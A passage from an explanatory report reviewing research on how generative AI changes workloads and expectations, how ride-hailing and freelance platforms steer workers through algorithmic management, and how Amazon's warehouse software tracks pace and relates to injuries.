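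System administrators, who keep an organisation's computers running, described a rising standard more directly. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy, 2026) reports interviews with 14 administrators and other IT professionals who used AI every day. One said a data job that used to take three or four days now took 15 to 30 minutes, and another said some two-month projects now took two weeks. Once colleagues had seen this speed, they started to treat it as normal.

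The interviewees also held themselves to the new baseline. One felt bad about doing research by hand because it took a whole day instead of half an hour. Managers often didn't see how much time the interviewees spent rewriting prompts, testing scripts and correcting mistakes. In the ratchet formula, a manager who overlooks this work will overestimate what a worker can produce in a normal day and set the target too high.

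Several participants described a "two-speed culture" in organisations where privacy or security rules stopped some teams from using AI. A team without AI could spend weeks on tasks that another team finished quickly, and so look lazy by comparison. The support worker who needs 24 minutes a ticket has the same problem. Abou Khamis and colleagues heard only from people who used AI, so they did not learn how the slower teams saw it.

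A much larger survey suggests that most public servants who use generative AI haven't noticed higher expectations. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public servants in ten countries. Among users, 79% said generative AI had improved their productivity and 67% said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work, but only 29% said it had increased what people expected of them.

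More than half of the South African users said that more was expected of them, compared with fewer than 20% in Britain, the United States and the seven EU countries. South Africans made up about three in ten of the generative AI users in the survey, and with fewer of them the overall figure would have been well below 29%.

South African public servants also used AI the most, and about half worked for organisations that had formally adopted it, compared with 19% in the EU. Heavier and more official use may therefore raise expectations. But the South African respondents were younger, and more of them were supervisors or worked in technology. Across the whole survey, nearly half of technology staff reported higher expectations, compared with around 20% in other professions. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited people through an online panel and did not weight the answers to match each country's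 workforce. They collected the answers in March 2025, so the results, published in November 2026, describe experience with older tools.

The most dramatic numbers come from ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring what employees do on their computers. It compared 10,584 people's activity in the 180 days before and the 180 days after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management software by 94%. Fortune (2026) reported that the increases across all types of work ranged from 27% to 346%.

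Cal Newport, in *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?*, compared this to the arrival of email. Email was quicker than faxes and voicemail, but people responded by sending messages back and forth all day. Newport also cited ActivTrak's finding that time spent on focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% among AI users and hardly changed among non-users.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused changes of this size. ActivTrak reports that the 10,584 people came from 376 companies, and they did not start using AI at random. Someone who has just taken on a bigger job will write more email and may turn to AI for help, in which case the extra work caused the AI use. A reader of Newport's article also objected that a monitoring company stands to gain from the message. Employers who fear that their staff are overloaded and distracted may well buy more monitoring.

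The figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the same report. TechIntelPro gives the average workday in ActivTrak's data as 8 hours 44 minutes, nine minutes shorter than before, with productive time up by 5% to 6 hours 36 minutes. Starting from about six and a quarter productive hours a day, an increase of even 27% in every type of work would add about an hour and forty minutes. The averages cover more people than the before-and-after comparison, and the categories may leave out part of the day, but the doubling of email still doesn't show that anyone's workload doubled.

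### Evidence of little change, or of more leisure

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect on email in a randomised experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draft emails and documents and summarise meetings. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents, but not what they wrote. Because the choice was random, bigger jobs or greater enthusiasm can't explain the difference between the groups.

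Before the experiment, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by an average of 1.3 hours, counting people who had access but didn't use it. Dillon and colleagues estimated a saving of 3.6 hours for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given it. That is roughly 1.3 hours divided by the share of people whom access turned into regular users, about 36%. This method credits the whole saving to regular users, so if occasional users also saved time, the true figure for regular users is below 3.6 hours.

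Time spent on email outside working hours also fell from its starting point of 2.2 hours a week, by 0.3 hours for everyone with access and 0.8 hours for regular users. For the bankers and lawyers with mobile email, it had increased. People replied to about as many conversations as before. Regular users replied about half an hour sooner on average, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

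Regular Copilot users gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", meaning blocks of at least half an hour in the working day without email activity. Some of that time may have been rest, since a long coffee break would also count. Time spent in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot most in meetings. People can change how they answer email on their own, but they need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting.

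Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, so they too had an interest in the result. But their study is much more convincing than ActivTrak's comparison because the researchers used random assignment and published their estimates.

Official records from Denmark cover a longer period. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combines two surveys with employment records for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful. The study compares changes in pay and hours among people and workplaces that took up AI with changes among others, a method called difference-in-differences. If pay and hours would otherwise have changed in the same way for both groups, any gap that opens between them is an effect of AI.

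*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a 2026 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper, ruled out effects of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. In a 37-hour week, 2% is about 45 minutes. But users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*.

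Since recorded hours did not fall, that hour probably stayed within the working day. Some of it went into new tasks. TechRadar reports that AI had created new work for 8.4% of the workers, such as teachers who had to watch for AI-assisted cheating. Recorded hours can't show whether people rested more or worked harder during the day, and they may miss unpaid work in the evening. The Danish results are therefore strong evidence against big changes in paid hours, but only weak evidence about pressure on workers.

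Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025, asking directly about rest and about how AI had changed the time each task took. People who had used AI for work in the past week reported that their working time, not counting breaks, had fallen by 3.8%. That is about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, although roughly half of the users had saved no time. Users also reported that the share of their day spent on leisure at work had risen by 1.3 percentage points.

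The survey also asked people to rate their current output against a baseline of 100 for their output before AI. Time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008). Suh and Oh concluded that workers with fixed quotas had mostly kept the gains as leisure at work. People who had saved more time were also more satisfied with their work, even after allowing for changes in output.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that output stayed the same, because it would also be zero if everyone had produced 10% more regardless of how much time they saved. The extra leisure is only about half an hour in a 40-hour week, less than the time people said they had saved, so some of that time must have gone to something else. All these figures are people's own estimates, and few people know exactly how long a task used to take. Still, the survey is the clearest sign so far that workers can keep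 some of the time an assistant saves them.

Most of the frequent AI users in the Gallup survey that Kemp described reported no change in mental effort, which is hard to reconcile with a general intensification of work. But Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at least a few times a week as a frequent user. In its 2026 figures, 30% of American workers met that definition, and only half of them used AI every day. Someone who asks a chatbot for help a few times a week may well notice no difference in effort.

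Software developers tend to use AI more intensively, but even among them the typical change was small. In *The Fast and Spurious*, Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 415 developers about their wellbeing, output, collaboration and efficiency. The median rating in every area fell in the "no change" range for both frequent and infrequent users. Exhaustion was about equally common in the two groups, at 65% and 63%.

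Frequent users of AI tools were more likely than other respondents to call their workload manageable (69% against 55%) and less likely to say they were losing interest in their work (46% against 60%). This may be because happier developers are keener to try new tools. Some respondents felt more pressure, and one described a growing expectation to deliver more simply because AI tools were available. But Afroz and colleagues found no sign that frequent users as a group were more worn out than the rest.

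### Why the studies disagree

The number of colleagues with the tool may be the most important difference. In the Copilot experiment, the median worker had one close colleague with access, or about 12% of the team. A whole office is unlikely to start answering faster because one person in eight finds it easier. At the technology company in Ranganathan and Ye's study, everyone could use AI and see what others did with it. This explanation also fits the American survey by Lazer and colleagues, in which workers reported higher demands more often where almost everyone used AI.

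Dillon and colleagues checked whether workers with more Copilot users around them behaved differently, and found no clear difference. But even in the half of the sample with more users around them, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence about habits but much weaker evidence about norms, because it can't show what happens when a whole team gets an assistant at once.

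Whether saved time raises expectations also depends on the type of work. The Korean workers with fixed quotas could finish early and rest, while people at a technology company could always start another feature. In the ten-country public-sector survey, technology staff were much more likely than others to report higher expectations. The developers who reported little change fit this pattern less well. However, Afroz and colleagues found them through open-source projects, and more than half worked for large organisations, where a backlog may grow more slowly than in a small, ambitious company.

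Some of the studies also measured different things, so their results can all be true. For example, an employee in Copenhagen might have a paid week of 37 hours both before and after she gets an assistant. She spends three fewer hours a week on email, and uses two of them to take on another client and one to have proper lunch breaks. Danish records would show no change, the Copilot data would show less email, and a survey might find more leisure. An interviewer who asked about her clients would hear that her job had grown.

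The tools also changed quickly between the studies. Workers in the Copilot experiment used early versions from 2023 and 2024, which mostly drafted and summarised on request. By 2025, employees at the technology company could leave several agents running in the background, and each might need checking during lunch. Six months may also be too short for managers to notice that people have spare time and raise their targets.

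Averages can hide rising expectations that affect only a few workplaces. According to Lazer and colleagues, 8% of workers accounted for half the hours that American workers said they saved with AI. If employers raised targets only for those 8%, national figures on pay and hours would barely change. A manager who held everyone else to the same targets would be asking most of the staff for output that their tools can't yet help them reach.

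## How apps steer gig workers who are free to refuse

Ride-hailing drivers and online freelancers can turn down any job, much as an office worker can ignore a suggested reply. Yet the companies that run the apps use algorithmic management to get many of them to work at particular times and places and to a fairly uniform standard. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) coined the term in *Working with Machines*, their study of Uber and Lyft.

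### Six functions

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research on software used to manage workers and identifies six ways employers use it. They direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding.

| Function | What the employer uses software to do | Example from ride-hailing |
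|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Limit what workers can see or do | Hiding the destination until the driver accepts |
| Recommending | Suggest the choice the employer prefers | Showing a map of areas with higher fares |
| Recording | Collect detailed data on the work | Counting every request a driver refuses |
| Rating | Turn data and customers' opinions into scores | Averaging passengers' stars |
| Replacing | Remove weak performers and bring in others | Closing the account of a driver with low ratings |
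| Rewarding | Give more work or money to those who comply | Guaranteeing hourly pay to drivers who accept 90% of requests |

Human managers do all of these things too, but software lets an employer do them continuously, for thousands of people at once, and often without workers knowing the reasons. An office appraisal may come months after the work, whereas Uber could immediately penalise a driver for refusing a trip.

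The same functions can also help people. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used software to recommend which messages to answer first. The charity found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Putting such messages first cut the wait for people at highest risk from 120 seconds to 39.

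### One driver's shift

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) gives the fullest account of how these functions worked together at Uber. From December 2014 to September 2015, Rosenblat and Stark collected about 1,350 items, mostly posts from five online driver forums, and interviewed seven drivers. People who post on forums may have more complaints than other drivers, so the collection can't show how most drivers felt, but it is better evidence about the rules all drivers worked under.

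The work shift below combines details from several American cities in those years. Uber has since changed how it sets pay, and the rules always differed from place to place.

Uber drivers choose when to start work, but when Uber changes its terms, they can't take another trip until they accept them. One driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, read one set of new terms and found that Uber's commission on larger cars had risen from 20% to 28%. He was free to refuse, but he would then have had no work from Uber.

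When a request arrives, an Uber driver has about 15 seconds to accept it. The screen shows the passenger's name, picture, rating and location, but not the destination or the fare. The driver refuses by letting the time run out. A single refusal has no immediate penalty, but it lowers the driver's acceptance rate, which Uber expected drivers to keep at 80% or 90%. At 90%, a driver who gets 20 requests can turn down two. Some women drivers refused men without profile pictures at night because they feared for their safety, and the system counted those refusals like any others.

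She may therefore accept a trip that hardly pays. The driver in Raleigh complained of going 15 minutes to pick someone up for a half-mile ride. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5, from which Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, leaving the driver at most $3.20. If the pickup took 15 minutes and the ride another five, she would earn at most $9.60 an hour before paying for petrol. Cancelling after learning the destination would also count against her. In San Francisco, Uber expected drivers to cancel no more than 5% of trips, and those who cancelled unprofitable ones risked "deactivation", the temporary or permanent loss of their account.

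Hiding the destination also has a benefit, since drivers find it harder to avoid passengers who are going to particular neighbourhoods.

Between trips, a coloured map shows Uber drivers where the company has raised fares because many passengers are waiting, a practice called surge pricing. Drivers can ignore the map without penalty. A driver who followed it to an area where fares were 3.5 times the normal rate could still get a trip at 1.5 times, because the passenger's location sets the fare and the request could come from just outside the area. Sometimes so many drivers arrived that the surge disappeared. After a passenger complained, Uber's support staff also warned one driver that cancelling ordinary trips to wait for a surge could lead to deactivation.

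Uber may also offer her a guaranteed hourly rate, such as $22. To get it, she typically has to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour, stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour and keep her rating high. She can decline the offer and work for ordinary fares, but if she accepts, these conditions make her work much like a scheduled shift.

Near the end of a ride, a ride-hailing app may automatically queue the next one. Kellogg and colleagues report that drivers could pause this queue, but it started again once they logged back in and accepted another ride. Drivers therefore have to refuse repeatedly, whereas accepting takes no further effort.

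Afterwards the passenger gives her between one and five stars. She needs an average of about 4.6 to keep her account, so four stars from every passenger is too low. After a one-star rating, she needs nine five-star ratings for the ten to average 4.6. Whether she offers bottled water or puts up with rudeness may affect her score, though nobody orders her to do either. Passengers can also mark her down for traffic or a high fare, which she does not control.

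When a driver tries to stop, the app displays "Are you sure you want to go offline?" with a notice that demand is very high. She can log off without a penalty, but she can't check the claim about demand. Rosenblat and Stark found that Uber used much the same language for measured surges and forecasts. They argued that such a message has more influence when it comes from a company that controls someone's work than it would as an advertisement.

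### What drivers did with their choices

Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities, along with 12 passengers, and studied 128 forum posts and 132 official company communications. Drivers accepted most requests, which the researchers attributed to the short time limit for responding, the lack of information about each request and the acceptance rate. But more than half of the drivers were not influenced by surge pricing.

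Requests and the surge map were both optional suggestions from the same apps, but refusing requests put a driver's account at risk, while ignoring the map meant only missing a possible higher fare. The penalty was probably not the only reason for the difference, since the map was also unreliable and 19 of the 21 drivers worked part time, some of them mainly to meet people. Still, drivers could disregard a suggestion fairly easily when there was no penalty for doing so.

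Drivers also found ways around the rules. One knew that Lyft's software sent more distant requests to people who had waited longer, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights. Others parked among other drivers' cars to avoid requests while still collecting an hourly guarantee. Drivers who didn't know these tricks had to take poor trips or let their acceptance rate fall.

Most of the drivers said they had enough control over which trips they got. A man who also drove a taxi disagreed. His taxi dispatcher showed him all the waiting requests, and on Thursdays at about four he could pick areas where people often wanted to go to the airport. On Uber and Lyft he could drive to the same streets but had to accept or refuse requests one at a time. Lee and colleagues suggested that the other drivers might not have missed this control because they had never had it, or because choosing their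 hours made up for it.

### Freelancers with freedom and deadlines

*Good Gig, Bad Gig* (Wood, Graham and colleagues, 2019) studied freelancers who used one of two large platforms to do jobs such as transcription, writing and programming for distant clients. It draws on interviews with 107 freelancers in the Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and a survey of 679 in Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa.

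In the survey, 72% of workers could choose or change the order of their tasks, and 74% could choose or change how they did them. The platforms took screenshots and counted keystrokes, but workers could easily evade this monitoring. One woman in the Philippines watched videos on a second screen that the software did not photograph. Many workers welcomed the monitoring because the platforms guaranteed payment for monitored hours.

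Ratings had much more influence. Clients scored the finished work, and the platforms ranked freelancers in search results partly by those scores. Uber could close a low-rated driver's account, whereas these platforms sent less work to freelancers with poor scores. A freelancer could therefore refuse a client's midnight request without losing their account, but might lose the client or the good review that would attract the next client.

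The same workers had much less control over their pace. More than half (54%) said they worked at very high speed, the same share said they lost sleep at night, and 80% said clients' demands determined their pace. One Kenyan woman said she could sleep when she wanted but had to work in the middle of the night because most jobs came from overseas. Respondents spent an average of 16 unpaid hours a week looking for work.

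Wood and colleagues blamed much of this on competition. A job could attract 50 proposals almost as soon as a client posted it, so freelancers promised tight deadlines. Those with scarce skills or a strong reputation could more easily risk losing a client. The survey was not a random sample, and only 30% of the people invited on one platform and 7% on the other replied, so the percentages may not hold for freelancers in general. But interviewees in all six countries described the same combination of demanding hours and freedom over how they worked.

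A platform's design also affects how freely workers can choose their hours. Kellogg and colleagues cite a comparison of three platforms for small online tasks. One, Amazon Mechanical Turk, let workers compete for each task, so they had to be constantly on call. Another, CloudFactory, controlled the flow of work more like an assembly line, and its workers could choose their hours more freely.

### Why small choices feel like control

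Many gig workers say they like the work despite the pressure apps put on them. Cameron (2024) explained this in *The Making of the Good Bad Job*, a seven-year study of ride-hailing based on interviews and observation. She argued that the apps constantly give drivers choices but keep each one narrow. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, she said a driver might complete a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the software more than a hundred times. Each time, the driver makes what she called a small but "very real" choice, such as whether to accept a ride, move or log off.

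Some drivers carefully follow the app's suggestions, hoping this will pay. Others try to manipulate it, for instance by refusing several rides in a row to push up the surge price. Both groups feel they are making decisions, and both stay online, which the company needs. Cameron calls this kind of work a "good bad job", one that people find attractive despite its serious structural problems.

She had started out believing the common story that gig work was terrible and exploitative. For a related study, she interviewed 63 drivers over five years and drove part time for Uber for three, according to Knowledge at Wharton. She found that most app-based workers enjoyed the work or at least preferred it to their alternatives. They may have judged the jobs available to them soundly, but the finding may also partly reflect who was still driving when she met them. By Uber's own figures, slightly more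 than half of the American drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later.

*Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) puts more weight on coercion. Burawoy, a sociologist, showed how American factory workers in the 1970s came to cooperate willingly with management. The paper argues that software at work relies on surveillance and decisions that workers can't understand, instead of producing the same kind of consent. Both explanations can apply to the same driver, who may enjoy choosing where to wait and still accept a bad trip because she fears losing her account. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to see how many trips drivers accept once refusals no longer count against them.

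### What drivers' pay records show

Drivers can only judge an offer well if they know what similar trips pay. In Britain, Uber used to pay them by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and extended it across the country by that summer. Under this system, Uber's software set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using some factors the company did not disclose. Uber stopped showing drivers the passenger's fare and banned them from asking about it.

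Binns, Stein and colleagues at Oxford (2025) got round this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by using data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the records a company keeps about them. With Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that represents gig workers, they analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

After inflation, Uber drivers' average pay per hour logged in and available fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and by that measure pay fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Much of the difference came from longer waits, for which Uber does not pay. All these figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

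Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company had said. But the median share rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, which held the average down. Uber tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, and drivers earned less per minute on them. At the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers a weekly average, but they can't tell from it which trips to refuse.

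Binns and colleagues also tested whether past experience still helped drivers predict their pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 means worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on trips in 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on trips in 2023. The next year's score recovered to 0.89, so drivers could in principle learn the new pattern. However, a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made all earlier experience useless. A change in the format of Uber's records in February 2022 may have affected the result.

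The study can't prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because the number of drivers and the demand for rides were changing too. It also covered only 258 of the country's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, all of whom had volunteered through a campaigning organisation. The finding that Uber's share now varies widely from trip to trip is more reliable, because it comes directly from the records.

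Drivers who don't know the app's rules may accept trips they don't want because they suspect a penalty for refusing. At a workshop for the study, one driver said that when no requests came, he wondered whether the system was withholding them because he had just refused two, and felt he had better accept the next one whether it suited him or not. The drivers whose pay held up did tend to accept somewhat more trips, but the difference was small and doesn't show that Uber rewarded them for it.

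### What flexibility is worth

Choosing their own hours benefits workers, especially those who couldn't take a job with fixed hours. Ipsos (2026), in a report with Uber, describes carers who work for short periods close to home, students who work more in the holidays, and people who cover a particular bill after losing a job. In a 2015 survey that Uber commissioned, 85% of drivers called flexibility a major reason for driving. Uber has an interest in these answers, but the drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed independently also named flexibility as a main advantage.

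Economists can put a price on choosing one's own hours by estimating the lowest pay a person would accept for each hour of the week. A father might drive for £15 an hour during the school day but need £30 at half past three, when he has to collect his children. A fixed shift that includes that hour at £15 would leave him £15 worse off than choosing his own hours, while someone with no commitments might lose nothing.

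A figure calculated this way covers only the freedom to choose when to work. The father might value that freedom highly and still want to see a trip's destination before accepting it. Flexible work also doesn't have to involve unpaid waiting. Because Uber doesn't pay drivers for that time, it can have many of them available at little cost, but each then waits longer for a passenger.

### What an ordinary assistant lacks

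A stream of optional suggestions can steer people when they are penalized for declining or can't see the alternatives. Uber's drivers faced both conditions. They could lose bonuses or their accounts for refusing requests, and they had to answer each request without knowing the destination or what would come next. None of these studies tested the two conditions separately in an experiment, so they can't show how strong either would be alone.

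Evidence from gig work is a poor guide to how strongly a mail program influences its users. Unlike a gig app, an ordinary assistant does not set its users' pay and cannot dismiss them. Someone who ignores a suggested reply loses a few seconds and can see the empty box for writing another. Gig apps and ordinary assistants are more alike in hiding alternatives. A navigation app that shows three routes leaves out all the others, but a driver can open another map without risking her income.

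Even when software only makes suggestions, an employer can punish workers who don't follow them. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software recommended sales targets to its salespeople, who earned commission. They couldn't see the reasons for its recommendations and often disagreed with them, so they only pretended to follow them. After a conflict over this, the company fired many of them.

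## How software sets the pace in warehouses

Pickers in Amazon warehouses take goods off the shelves for customers' orders. Unlike ride-hailing drivers, who can refuse a trip, they can't refuse the next item. Software counts every item they handle and times the gaps in between. Much of what outsiders know about this system comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report that staff of the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) wrote for its chairman, Bernie Sanders, after an 18-month investigation.

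Nearly 500 workers sent the committee their stories, and its staff conducted 135 interviews. Workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, and Amazon supplied 285 documents. People with complaints had more reason to respond, so their accounts are better evidence of how the system works than of how often it causes problems.

### From scan to warning

In a warehouse with robots, tall shelves travel to the picker's workstation. She finds the item, scans it and puts it in a bin. Each scan records who handled which item and when, and the software uses these times to calculate her rate, the number of items she handles per hour. Pickers told the committee that they had to handle up to 450 items an hour. Workers who sealed small packages with a machine had to do 600, or one every six seconds.

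The software also calculates the average time between scans, which Amazon calls takt time. One worker had to keep his average to 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including time spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a broken machine.

Amazon counts longer gaps separately. It records "unknown idle time" when a worker is logged on but inactive, or has been logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. More than an hour of it in one shift counts as "time off task". In 2020 Amazon used a stricter definition, under which time off task started to count after five unplanned minutes between scans.

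Each week Amazon compares workers' rates with those of colleagues doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline once they have worked 160 hours for the company. In 2020 this applied only to those who also worked at half the expected rate or less, but the committee could not find out whether that condition still held.

Managers may coach a slow worker before disciplining her. In at least several warehouses, junior managers had to talk to the slowest workers every shift and ask them for their target and current rate. One form included a question about whether the worker took less than a second to read the screen. The junior managers' bosses judged them by the results. A worker who doesn't speed up may get a written warning, then a final warning, and then lose her job, though Amazon told the committee that it rarely dismisses people this way.

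Suppose a picker works a ten-hour shift with two half-hour breaks and a target of 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. She goes to the toilet three times. Each trip takes nine minutes, including six minutes of walking, because the building is huge. A jammed shelf then holds her up for 15 minutes, bringing her idle time to 42 minutes.

For the other 498 minutes she works at exactly the target speed of 300 items an hour and picks 2,490 items, which averages 277 an hour over the nine hours. To average 300, she would have had to pick 325 an hour whenever she was at her station. A week later, a manager asks about the 42 minutes, but she has forgotten the jam. If he excuses only the 18 minutes of walking, she still has to explain the 24 minutes she spent in the toilet or waiting for the shelf.

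In December 2023, an Amazon warehouse employee with 48 minutes of unexplained idle time in one morning told a manager that he had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34. Some workers now time their own interruptions or write them in a notebook, because managers may not ask about them until days or weeks later.

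### What has changed since the time-sheet

Crowley's monitor recorded when ironworkers arrived and left, but someone had to watch them to find out what they did in between. A scanner records every action as part of the job, at almost no extra cost. Amazon can also use these records to compare thousands of workers automatically, whereas an eighteenth-century clerk would have needed weeks to rank a workforce by speed.

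Unlike a fixed number of hours, a ranking always puts five people in a group of 100 in the slowest 5%, even if everyone works 10% faster than last month. The older rule about half the expected rate would protect most of them, provided the expected rate didn't change.

A target may not stay fixed. In its reply to the committee, Amazon wrote that it bases expectations on what the team at each site is achieving in a given week, with adjustments for factors such as the season. The company argued that it therefore asks only for what the vast majority of workers have shown they can do. But a target set this way can also rise whenever a team speeds up, without anyone announcing it. This is a version of the ratchet effect in which the whole team's output raises the target, so one person who holds back hardly affects the result. In a team of 100, a picker who handles 30 fewer items an hour lowers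 the average by 0.3.

Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas, and says employees can check their own performance at any time. Some workers told the committee they could see their rate on a screen or the target on a whiteboard. Others learned they had fallen behind only when a manager told them, and one described an "existential dread" about not knowing the number.

### Keeping up, playing along and resisting

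Many workers skip safety steps to keep up. Amazon trains them to use a ladder for high shelves and ask a colleague to help with heavy items, but both take time, and workers told the committee that they often did neither. Some ate instead of stretching or doing breathing exercises during the 30-second breaks that appear on their screens.

Amazon also offers games in which a worker advances by completing tasks faster. An internal form for junior managers listed a 20% productivity gain among players, though this may be because keen workers play more. Amazon says the games are voluntary and aren't meant to make people work faster. One worker said they broke up the monotony but had also taken a toll on her body. Some warehouses held contests with small prizes for speed, although company policy forbade rewards for working faster.

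Sociologists have asked why people keep up with such a system. In *Prime suspect*, Vallas, Johnston and Mommadova (2022) examined how Amazon controls its warehouse workers. Researchers in this field often call Amazon's methods "techno-economic despotism", meaning that workers obey both because software watches them and because they need the money.

A later study, *Coercion, Consent, and Class Consciousness* (Vallas and Kronberg, 2023), combined interviews with a survey and found that digital surveillance made many Amazon workers feel alienated from their work and exploited by the company. But Amazon also hires many people in precarious circumstances, who tended to see the same conditions differently. Someone who has just escaped unemployment may value a steady wage more than she resents the scanner. These differences make it harder to form a union, since workers need to agree that they have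 a common problem.

*Coercion and Consent under Techno-Economic Despotism*, an interview study at Amazon's oldest warehouse in Poland, argues that researchers who look only at coercion miss the positive things workers find in the job, which also help keep them working.

Open resistance is difficult partly because of the software. Delfanti's *Machinic dispossession and augmented despotism* draws on interviews with workers and managers to describe how barcodes and algorithms assign and monitor work. In early factories, a few people who stopped work at the right place could hold up everyone else. Delfanti's *The Warehouse. Workers and Robots at Amazon* describes systems that reroute orders when workers sabotage them. A few workers who slow down may therefore lower their own rates without delaying many parcels.

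Most of this research covers a single company. *At the Mercy of the Market* (2025) points out that studies of one company can't show whether e-commerce warehouses are so harsh because of competition for online shoppers or for some other reason.

### Does a faster pace injure people?

When the pandemic began in March 2020, Amazon stopped monitoring how fast people worked, stopped disciplining them for working slowly and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, which lasted until May. Injury rates in its warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level.

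An internal team, Project Soteria, tried to find out why. It analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible causes. The team concluded that pausing discipline and giving people more time off had both reduced injuries. In some warehouses a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

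The team asked Amazon to keep the pause while the research continued, and to test more generous time off. According to documents the Senate HELP Committee obtained, senior leaders refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries without slowing the work. When Amazon resumed speed-related discipline in October 2020, it narrowed it to the slowest 3% of workers, but later went back to 5%.

Soteria's data were impressive, but the pandemic changed many other things at the same time, including customer demand and who came to work. Pain may also come before the warnings rather than result from them. For example, a picker with a sore back might slow down, get a warning and report the injury a week later. A worker with plenty of time off may rest a sore shoulder at home and never report it.

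In 2022 another internal team, Core AI, examined Soteria's later finding that faster work at robotic sites was associated with more injuries, and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, and called this "frailty".

But a comparison between fast and slow workers can't show what happens when one person speeds up. Strong, experienced pickers may be fast and seldom get hurt, yet each could still be safer at a slower pace. Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time, so some of its slow workers may have been slow because they were already injured. It also had no data on targets, and noted that people with high targets might rush and hurt themselves.

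A third team, Project Elderwand, studied repetition and calculated around 2021 that pickers at robotic sites should handle at most 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to limit the risk of back injury. They handled 2,398 on average. The team estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains and damaged discs, by 19.1%.

That estimate looks optimistic. Going from 2,398 items to 1,940 is itself a 19.1% cut, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of items. The team also reported that injury risk rises by 0.7 to 0.9% for every extra 100 items. If those are relative increases, removing 458 items would lower the risk by only about 3 to 4%.

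Elderwand proposed using the workstation software to make people take breaks when they worked too fast to stay within the limit. Amazon ran a small trial and decided not to adopt the proposal. Amazon says the trial showed that forced breaks were ineffective. However, according to its plan, the trial would be too small to measure any effect on injuries, and an Amazon witness testified that the software had failed to enforce the limit. The trial therefore showed that this program didn't work, but not whether fewer repetitions would reduce injuries.

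Amazon rejects all the committee's conclusions. It calls the Soteria study flawed and says it never used it. It also cites a case in Washington state, where a judge heard six weeks of testimony and threw out safety citations against the company, ruling that the state regulator had not proved the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision survived an appeal. The ruling is a serious setback for the claim that the pace is dangerous, but it does not prove that the pace is safe.

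Amazon's other main argument is that its deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers and cutting out steps. Delivery speed is therefore a poor measure of how quickly each picker works, and it can't show whether a higher picking rate causes injuries.

### Robots and two kinds of injury

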